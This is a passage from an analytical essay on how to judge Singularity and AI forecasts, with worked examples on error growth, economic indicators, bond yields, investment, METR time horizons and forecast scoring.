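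The choice of forecasters also affects the result. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the most accurate one he could score got 10%. People may become well known as futurists because their predictions are exciting, and exciting predictions are usually less likely to come true. Karnofsky chose the three novelists because they had thought seriously about technology and were not famous merely for being right. Luu picked his more accurate forecasters, including Yegge, from memory, and admits this could have biased his comparison.

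The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. But someone who always bets against dramatic change can't tell us when it will come. Similarly, some of Kurzweil's successes in Luu's audit were safe predictions, such as that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019, and successes like these give us little reason to believe his bolder predictions.

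### Why errors grow with distance

A forecast that extends a trend can be wrong because something unexpected happens later or because the forecaster measured the trend wrongly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how both errors grow and tested the result on the costs of 53 technologies.

They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Imagine a drunk man on a moving walkway. The walkway carries him forward at a steady speed, which is the drift, and he also staggers a random distance forwards or backwards each second. He doesn't return to where he would have been without the last stagger, so the staggers accumulate. In the same way, a technology's cost changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from wherever the cost has ended up. In symbols, if y is the logarithm of the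 cost,

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

where μ is the drift. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps.

Let K be the typical size (the standard deviation) of a year's shock. After τ years there have been τ new shocks. If they are independent, their variances add up, so together they have a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past changes, and the variance of that estimate is K²/m. She then applies the same mistaken drift to every year of the forecast, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The total is roughly

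variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Suppose the cost of a battery has fallen by an average of 10% a year over the past 20 years, with a typical yearly shock of about 10%, so m is 20 and K is 0.1. For a forecast five years ahead, the term in brackets is 5 + 25/20, or 6.25. Its square root is 2.5, so the typical error is 2.5 times a single year's shock. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the term is 20 + 400/20, or 40, and the typical error is 6.3 times a single year's shock.

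| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range that should contain the cost about two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $81 to $100 |
| 5 | $59 | $46 to $76 |
| 20 | $12 | $6.50 to $23 |
| 40 | $1.50 | $0.50 to $4.40 |

At 20 years, the two sources of error are equally large. Beyond that, the error in the estimated trend matters more, so it is risky to forecast further ahead than the data go back. We can also express the error in cost as an error in time. The forecaster expects the battery to cost $12 in 20 years, but it could easily reach that price six years earlier or later.

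To test the model, Farmer and Lafond forecast each technology's cost from various past dates, using only data from before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the forecast's time horizon much as the model predicted, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good or bad years to come in runs. Such runs make errors larger than in the battery example.

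The test also showed that cost trends differ widely between technologies. The price of coal had no long-term trend over 150 years. Nuclear power in the United States became two or three times as expensive, though experts kept forecasting costs at about a third of the actual figure. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year from 1980. At that rate, a panel that cost 82 cents per watt in 2013 would have cost about 26 cents in 2024. The actual price was around 10 cents, so the simple trend was too pessimistic.

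Under Wright's law, costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, so forecasters predict costs from total production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts that included this cause were only slightly more accurate than those that extended the trend over time. The two methods usually made errors of similar size in the same direction.

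These results support Kurzweil's basic method of extending cost trends, as long as he gives a range that widens the further ahead he forecasts. They give less support to the conclusions he draws from the trends. According to Luu, the futurist Patrick Dixon roughly predicted the fall in the cost of phone lines, but concluded that people would have many lines in their homes. They bought mobile phones instead. Someone could likewise forecast the price of computing in 2045 correctly and still be wrong about what people, or machines, will do with it.

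### Dates for intelligent machines

Researchers began to predict thinking machines almost as soon as they had computers. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known claims, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the researchers of the 1960s were far too optimistic. Dreyfus was right about the following decades, though computers later did several things he had doubted they could do.

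Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had earlier studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some idea of when it would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. Two predictions that far apart can't both be nearly right, so many of these forecasters must have been badly wrong, though we don't yet know which.

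Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test the Maes–Garreau claim, that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just in time for them to enjoy. The writer Kevin Kelly named it after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist who noticed the pattern in predictions about uploading minds to computers, and the journalist Joel Garreau. If the claim were true of AI, a 30-year-old would tend to predict it in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20. Armstrong and Sotala compared each forecaster's predicted date with his remaining life expectancy and found no such pattern.

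The study found that about a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. This could be mistaken for the Maes–Garreau effect, the tendency to predict that a technology will arrive just within the forecaster's lifetime, because most adults can expect to live another 20 years. A date 20 years away is soon enough to interest readers and far enough away that nobody will check it for a while, but some forecasters may have had good reasons for choosing it.

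Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. The researcher Katja Grace later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So the collection shows that experts disagreed widely, but it doesn't show that they knew no more than amateurs.

The most famous Singularity forecasts have fared as follows:

| Forecast | Date | Where it stands |
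|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge: people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Nobody had created it, but people can dispute whether they had the means |
| Vinge: he would be surprised by a Singularity outside these dates | 2005 to 2030 | None came before 2005, and the end date is still open |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 will buy the computing power of a human brain | About 2023 | Missed, by his own estimate of the brain |
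| Kurzweil: a machine will match human intelligence | By 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's claim about the brain is the easiest to check. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations a second. At the start of 2023, the fastest graphics card for home computers cost $1,600 and did about 80 trillion a second at ordinary precision. That was 250 times too slow, or about eight doublings short. At lower precision the card was faster, but still tens of times too slow. However, companies can connect thousands of such chips, so the missed price target doesn't prevent them from building an intelligent machine.

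His claim about human intelligence can also be judged by a fairly clear rule. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by the end of 2029 a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. Language models have already passed five-minute versions, but the bet requires two-hour interviews.

Kurzweil has pushed back some of his other dates. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years. However, he was right when he predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000.

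### Recent forecasts have erred both ways

Since 2022, people who expected slow progress on tests of AI have often been wrong too. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when a machine would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Institute's follow-up, experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%.

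The panel expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to become cheaper much faster than it did. So a general habit of underestimating progress doesn't fully explain why the panel underestimated AI.

The Institute has since found the same pattern in a newer panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, if AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The same people expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but that is not enough reason to move their AGI dates earlier, because they may be right about everything else a professional does.

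*AI 2027*, the scenario of an intelligence explosion, was wrong in the opposite direction. Its authors graded their 2025 predictions early the next year and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, though most of the events they described were on schedule. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, reaching the scenario's end-of-2027 developments would take until about the middle of 2029. Self-grading is usually a reason for suspicion, but the authors had little reason to invent a result that showed their forecast was too fast.

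One of their misses shows how a faulty test can affect a forecast's grade. They expected AI systems to solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by mid-2025. The best score that summer was about 75%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so even a perfect programmer might not have scored 85%. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which would have inflated their scores.

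On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from after 2040 in 2021 to around 2031 by early 2025, then later again, to October 2032, by July 2026. If forecasters were using all their evidence, nobody should have been able to predict which way they would change their minds next. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that they were reacting too slowly, though a series of surprises could also explain it.

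The Metaculus date is much earlier than the Institute's 2050 partly because the questions differ. The Metaculus question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. The Institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Neither event would by itself be a Singularity.

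### What success on a test shows

A machine that wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad can solve difficult problems that have known answers and take a few hours. That matters for Good's argument, because a machine that couldn't do this would be unlikely to design better machines. But an olympiad doesn't test other parts of research, such as choosing which problems to work on, running slow experiments and noticing when a result is wrong.

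Suppose Anna expects an intelligence explosion by 2035. Ben expects machines to become superb mathematicians while progress continues at a steady pace, and Clara doesn't expect them to win a gold medal in a mathematics competition until 2035. The gold medal in 2025 is strong evidence against Clara's view. It hardly helps to choose between Anna's and Ben's views, because both expected it. They disagree about whether each generation of machines will make the next one come sooner, which the competition doesn't measure.

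## What signs should appear before a Singularity?

A leading indicator supports a Singularity forecast only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose you suspect that your neighbours are about to move house. Cardboard boxes in their hall would be weak evidence, because people also buy boxes to clear out an attic. An estate agent measuring the rooms would tell you more, because agents rarely measure the homes of people who are staying.

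The likelihood ratio measures this. Suppose you give a Singularity by 2050 a 10% chance, and you are watching for American productivity, or output per hour of work, to grow faster than 3% a year for five years in a row. You think there is a 60% chance of this by 2035 if a Singularity is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4. Your odds were 1 to 9, so if productivity grows that fast, they become 4 to 9, and your confidence rises from 10% to about 31%. If it doesn't by 2035, your confidence falls to about 5%.

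A sign also has to come early enough. A removal van outside the door is nearly conclusive, but by then the neighbours are leaving.

Kurzweil's forecasts implied a sign of this kind. He expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year or more from about 2002. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, it has since grown faster than 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle".

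### An economy that runs on computers

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) derived a list of signs from a model of economic growth. He argued that cheap computing need not make the economy grow faster. People still need food, which phones can't provide, and a bakery with free computers still needs flour, ovens and bakers. The effect on growth depends on how easily businesses can substitute computers and software, which he called information capital, for other inputs.

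Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper compared with labour. If businesses then use about 10% more of it per worker, its share of their spending stays the same and the elasticity is 1. If they use only 5% more, the elasticity is about 0.5 and the share falls, so computing could become almost free without mattering much. If they use 20% more, the elasticity is about 2 and the share rises.

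When the elasticity is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. In Nordhaus's model,

growth of output = S × (improvement of capital + growth in the amount of capital) + (1 − S) × growth of labour

where S is capital's share of income. As S approaches 1, labour hardly affects output, and people can use machines to make more machines.

To see what happens then, suppose machines improve by 10% a year, people spend a fifth of all output on making more of them, and none wear out. At first each unit of machinery produces half a unit of output a year, so the stock of machinery grows by 10% a year and output by about 20%. Seven years later each unit produces twice as much, so the stock grows by 20% a year and output by about 30%. Output is growing by about 50% a year after 14 years and 90% after 21. The growth rate rises without limit, but output, unlike the population in von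 Foerster's formula, is finite at every date.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labour force, information capital that improved by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

It takes that long because an elasticity of 1.25 is only slightly above 1. At that value, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Going from 40:60 to 80:20 multiplies the ratio by six, so effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 6⁵, or nearly 8,000. If machines improved by 10% a year, this would take 94 years, or less if more machines were also made.

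Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. In Good's argument, machines speed up innovation, so an intelligence explosion might begin without the gradual changes that Nordhaus looked for.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus compared his model with American statistics. He changed the list of tests in a 2017 revision of the paper:

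| What should happen | Result in 2015 | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods that are getting cheaper fastest | Negative | Left out of the list |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Negative | Left out |
| Capital grows ever faster compared with output | Negative | Negative |
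| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive | Positive |
| Wages grow ever faster | Negative | Left out |
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Not listed | Ambiguous |
| Hidden gains from computers appear as higher productivity in other industries | Not listed | Negative |

People quote different scores for these tests because the lists differ. The economy passed two of seven tests in 2015 and two of six in 2017. In his post, Hanson counts four failures out of six for 2015 because he leaves out the test of consumer spending. Nordhaus removed that test from the 2017 list because, in his model, changes in what people buy can raise growth but can't make it rise without limit. The version he published in 2021 kept the six topics from 2017.

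Most of the failures were clear. Real wages in the whole economy grew by 2% a year in the 1990s but by only 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013. The price of capital goods relative to wages fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and by 0.5% a year after that. The elasticity, which matters most in the model, was too close to 1 to tell whether it was above or below 1.

Both positive results point to a distant date. Nordhaus defined the Singularity as growth above 20% a year, which the simulation reaches when capital's share of income passes 80%. The share was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% in 85 years, around 2100. Nordhaus gave a margin of 20 years either way. If he had used the trend since 1990, about 0.2 points a year, the wait would have been around two centuries, more than a century longer.

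The share of income going to capital is also weak evidence, because it can rise for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement errors. A rising share of information capital would be a more specific sign, but in 2012 software was only 1.6% of all private capital, and the share of computers had fallen since 1990.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces, since many apps are free. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought about three-quarters of information technology. If the technology had made airlines much more efficient, for example, their measured productivity would have risen. He also valued the time people spent online for personal use at about 0.7% of national output. If none of this value had existed in 1995, leaving it out would have lowered measured growth by only 0.04 percentage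 points a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. His data ended years before language models came into wide use, so the tests need repeating.

### A tracker with stated rules

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats some of Nordhaus's tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators, including three kinds that Nordhaus used, and classifies each one by a fixed rule.

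For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019. It then freezes the trend at its 2010 level, simulates many possible histories with the usual ups and downs, and compares the latest year's average with these simulations. A reading in the lowest fifth counts as contradictory evidence, one in the highest fifth as mild evidence, one in the highest twentieth as strong evidence, and anything between the lowest and highest fifths as neutral.

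On 1 July 2026 the results were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |
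| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Six of 12 indicators landed in the top fifth, compared with the two or three or so expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. This result is weaker than the count implies because three of the six measure the growing importance of computers and software in overlapping ways.

The word "strong" is also misleading. The percentile shows how surprising a reading would be if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level. But capital's share was already rising before 2010, and the lab itself notes that it "continues its historical upward trend". People who don't expect a Singularity would also have predicted this, so the likelihood ratio can't be far above 1. The lab froze the trend deliberately, because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. That is a reasonable choice for a gradual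 transition, but it makes the continuation of an old trend look like new evidence.

The two supply-chain indicators are more specific. If you buy a phone, some of the money pays workers and some pays the owners of machines, at the phone company, its suppliers and their suppliers. If the owners' share reached 100%, machines could make more machines without any paid human work, which hardly anyone expects outside a transition of this kind. In electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly. However, we can learn little about an early stage from a flat share, because people might still be doing a small but necessary part of the work shortly before machines do all of it.

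Economists sometimes disagree about which way a sign should move. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, which would raise the ratio of capital to output. The Stanford lab left this test out because better machines should eventually produce more output per unit of capital, which would lower the ratio. A change in the ratio can't count against forecasters until they choose a direction.

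### Has productivity growth picked up?

The tracker rates productivity as neutral, but the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had been more optimistic in February. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average of 1.4% over the previous decade.

Brynjolfsson explains the rise with a J-curve. When a major technology arrives, companies spend years reorganising their work and training staff, and measured productivity falls. Later, this investment produces results and productivity rises. He thinks the United States is now entering the second stage.

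The Decoder suggests instead that building data centres may itself have raised output, whether or not using AI makes anyone work faster. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, and that the recent rise probably comes from causes older than generative AI.

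Even if Brynjolfsson is right, a few years of strong productivity growth would be weak evidence of a Singularity, because an ordinary technology boom would also produce a year like 2025. American productivity growth rose in the 1990s, when businesses were buying computers and connecting them to the internet, and slowed after the mid-2000s.

Statistics may also record the spread of AI late. In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) give one reason. A hospital that buys a computer records an investment, but one that rents AI through a subscription records a running cost, so its accounts omit part of the capital it uses. The researchers expect income shares to lag while companies reorganise, and suggest watching the quality-adjusted price of AI services because it should fall first. But we would also expect that price to fall if AI became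 only a cheap and useful tool.

### What do investors expect?

Prices in financial markets can change as soon as enough people expect an event, before it happens. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should therefore rise well before a Singularity, whether people expect it to enrich them or kill them. If you expect to be fifty times richer in 20 years, you have little reason to save now, and the same is true if you expect to be dead. Borrowers would have to offer much higher interest to persuade you to lend.

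In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of their consumption. Suppose impatience adds 1% a year and consumption normally grows 2% a year, for a rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that 20 normal years would be followed by 10 years of 20% annual consumption growth, the yearly rate on a 30-year loan would be 9%.

In May 2026, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.7%, so lenders as a group are not certain of explosive growth. But the same theory shows that they could think it fairly likely. If they gave the boom a 50% chance, the rate would be 4.8%, and if they gave it a 10% chance, it would be only 3.3%. The rate rises so little because an extra dollar is worth hardly anything to people who have become very rich, so lenders value the bond mainly for what it would pay in the ordinary future. A difference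 of 0.3 percentage points is easy to miss, since government borrowing and fears about inflation move rates by more than that.

Event studies try to avoid this problem by looking only at the days around a piece of news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to their model, investors had either lowered their expectations of growth or come to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. We'd expect the opposite if each release had convinced investors that a Singularity was closer. However, there were few major releases in those two years, and other news also affected bonds in the same weeks.

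Companies' spending suggests much higher expectations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) studied Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022 and expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. They asked how much more productive AI would have to become to justify this spending.

Their calculation starts from the assumption that servers last four years, so companies replace a quarter of them each year. If the $155 billion in 2022 was all replacement, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. Now suppose AI becomes *x* times as productive, so that they want *x* times as much equipment. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, they have to replace a quarter of the old stock, buy the extra equipment, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock three times:

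620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x) = 2,452

The right-hand side is the companies' actual and expected investment over those years, in billions of dollars, which makes *x* about 2.7. Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, but if the companies invest no more in 2027 than in 2026, *x* is still about 2.4.

To look beyond 2027, Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. With no further boom, the first one adds 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. With two more, which they call the "singularity" scenario, the total is 58 points. Even if all that growth came in only four years, it would average about 12% a year, well short of Nordhaus's 20%. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the 25% chance of their singularity comes from that assumption rather than from the investment data.

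Their model also helps explain why bonds and investment seem to give conflicting signs. In the model, the interest rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. People who expect large but very uncertain gains want compensation for the risk, and they still value safe bonds in case the gains never come.

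Wachter and Wachter say that the investment shows only that managers believe the boom has happened. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. AI companies may also be overspending because each hopes to win most of the same market. The high spending is good evidence that managers expect AI to be very profitable, but much weaker evidence that they are right. It is weaker still as evidence that a Singularity will follow, because cheap automation of office work could make the data centres profitable without one.

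### Measuring the machines directly

Researchers can measure what AI systems do without waiting for effects on the economy. METR gives a system tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, where a task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. The system's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

| System | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
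| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%.

A longer horizon, like the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, hardly helps to distinguish an intelligence explosion from steady progress. The doubling time should help more, because each doubling should come sooner than the last if AI systems are speeding up AI research. METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over 2019 to 2025. That is some evidence of acceleration, but companies also spent far more on computing and research over the same period. Later estimates,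 including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months.

METR can no longer measure the horizon well. In May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. Adding more is slow and expensive, since METR must also find out how long they take people. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to a working month in a little over a year. To detect a change in that pace, METR would need tasks that take people weeks, and each new system might soon require longer ones.

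AI companies publish figures that bear more directly on Good's argument. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

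Nobody outside the companies can easily check these figures, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. Independent evidence is scarce. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues tested AI systems on two questions from unpublished research papers. The systems did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but they show why AI's share of the work can rise much faster than the amount of good research.

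### Early signs and late ones

Signs differ in when they would change as well as in how much they would tell us. The table gives my rough guesses for an intelligence explosion that begins in software:

| Sign | When it would probably change | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in data centres | Early | A bubble, or ordinary automation |
| Real interest rates | Early if most lenders are convinced, otherwise late | Government borrowing |
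| Time horizons | Early | More spending on research |
| AI's share of AI research | Early | A change in how companies count |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Fairly late | A long-running trend towards software |
| Productivity growth | Late | A technology boom, or a few good years |
| Capital's share of income | Late | Housing, or errors in measurement |
| Economic growth above 20% a year | During the Singularity | Recovery from a war or a deep recession |

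The late signs are useful if the transition takes decades, as it does in Nordhaus's simulation, but a fast transition could be well under way before they are clear. Suppose fully automated companies produce 0.1% of national output and double their production every three months. A year later they produce 1.6%, which adds only 1.5 percentage points to growth, and economists could reasonably attribute this to an ordinary boom. By the end of the second year, the companies produce about a quarter as much as the whole economy did at the start. Quarterly figures would show the change only a few months sooner. The Stanford tracker would be slower because it averages over a year to reduce noise.

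The lack of an economic boom is good evidence against Kurzweil's expectation of fast growth since 2002, but little evidence for or against a sudden explosion in 2030. Anyone who forecasts a sudden explosion can fairly ignore this year's productivity figures, but then has to name some other sign that should change first.

Some economists want governments to prepare before the signs are clear. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, argues that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Preparing may be sensible even if a Singularity is unlikely, just as it is sensible to insure a house you don't expect to burn down.

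Even the early signs might give little warning. Nordhaus observes that an airline doubles its output per pilot when it goes from two pilots to one, and that output per pilot becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. Research could change in a similar way because, as Thorstad pointed out, the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If machines do 26% of the work instantly, research is at most 1.35 times as fast as before. That limit rises to five times at 80% and a hundred times at 99%. Most of the speed-up would come as people handed over the last few tasks, so a company could report steady progress in automation for years and then see its research accelerate within months.

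## Can a forecaster be tested without waiting for the date?

Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045, which is too late to help anyone who has to decide today whether to believe him. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test forecasters sooner, but all of them require the forecaster to have made claims that could turn out to be wrong.

### Turning a claim into a question

A testable forecast states an event, a date, a probability and a resolution rule, which settles whether the event has happened. Kurzweil's prediction of a rupture in human history has a date but no probability or rule. We could rewrite it like this:

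> There is a 50% chance that world output, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 20% in at least one year through 2045, as measured by the World Bank's first estimate.

The 50% is only an example, and the 20% is Nordhaus's threshold. People who disagree about almost everything else could now agree about who was right. But the new question is only about output, while Kurzweil was writing about technology and what it would do to human life. The answer could be yes because the world was recovering from a war, though we can exclude recoveries by comparing output with its previous peak. The answer could also be no while machines in a laboratory were redesigning themselves every week, if their work hadn't yet affected what people buy. No rule about output will capture everything Kurzweil meant. The strict horizon claim is even harder to rewrite, because it doesn't name an event.

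Some rules list many conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks in one question whether AI will take basic freedoms away from large numbers of people by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Another solution is to let a particular person decide how a question resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* mentions a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This rule is short and easy to apply, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinions as well as the progress of AI.

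### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it without knowing much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. She is less well calibrated, because one in five of her favourites won instead of one in ten, but her forecast is much more useful.

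The Brier score rewards her for this. For each question it is

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Over all 100 cardinals, the scores of the first forecaster add up to 0.99 and those of the second to 0.85. (Some tournaments, including the one that Mellers and colleagues studied, also count the error for the event not happening, which doubles the score.)

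The score also discourages exaggeration. If you think rain is 70% likely and say so, you can expect an average score of 0.21. If you say 100%, you can expect 0.30.

It is less good at rewarding skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does moderately well on the coin tosses averages about 0.10 and wins, because lower scores are better. A Singularity within the next few years would be a rare event, so the winner of such a test might not be the best person to forecast it.

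### What a single date can settle

Suppose forecaster A gives a 50% chance of a Singularity by 2030 and forecaster B gives 5%. If no Singularity happens by then, the result favours B by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should then be about 66% confident that B was the better guide. If it does happen, the result favours A by 0.50/0.05, or 10 to 1. A bold forecaster therefore loses little credibility when nothing happens, which is the more likely result if B is right.

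The question of whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists has the same problem. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he doesn't affirm it, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

A forecast with no date can never be shown to be wrong. Someone who believes a Singularity is coming but doesn't know when can still make a testable forecast by giving a probability for each decade. Each decade that passes without a Singularity then counts slightly against her forecast.

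It takes on the order of 100 questions to tell skill from luck, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, an article by a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters. The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Twenty questions about AI in 2030 may all depend on whether progress speeds up, so a forecaster who assumes that it will has made something like one bet. In a large tournament where a few people make that bet, one of them will probably win if progress is fast. Paleka and colleagues describe a contest winner who admitted to choosing his answers to maximize his chance of coming first rather than their accuracy.

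### Nearer questions that bear on the distant one

Forecasters can look for questions that will be resolved by 2030 and whose answers should change their forecasts for 2045. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a Singularity by 2045. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will run a research laboratory without human help by 2030. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 5%. She expects her estimate to move by 8 percentage points on average, so the question is informative. A more dramatic event might raise her estimate to 90%, but if she gives that event only a one in a thousand chance, she expects an average move of less than a fifth of a point.

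The Forecasting Research Institute used this principle to build conditional trees. Between 2022 and 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked which events would most change each person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely these events were and how much each would change their own estimates of that chance. On average, the new questions resolving by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor about the Turing test, one of the popular questions, scored 0.27% of the maximum possible. The most informative new question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and a poor response to them, scored 6.34%.

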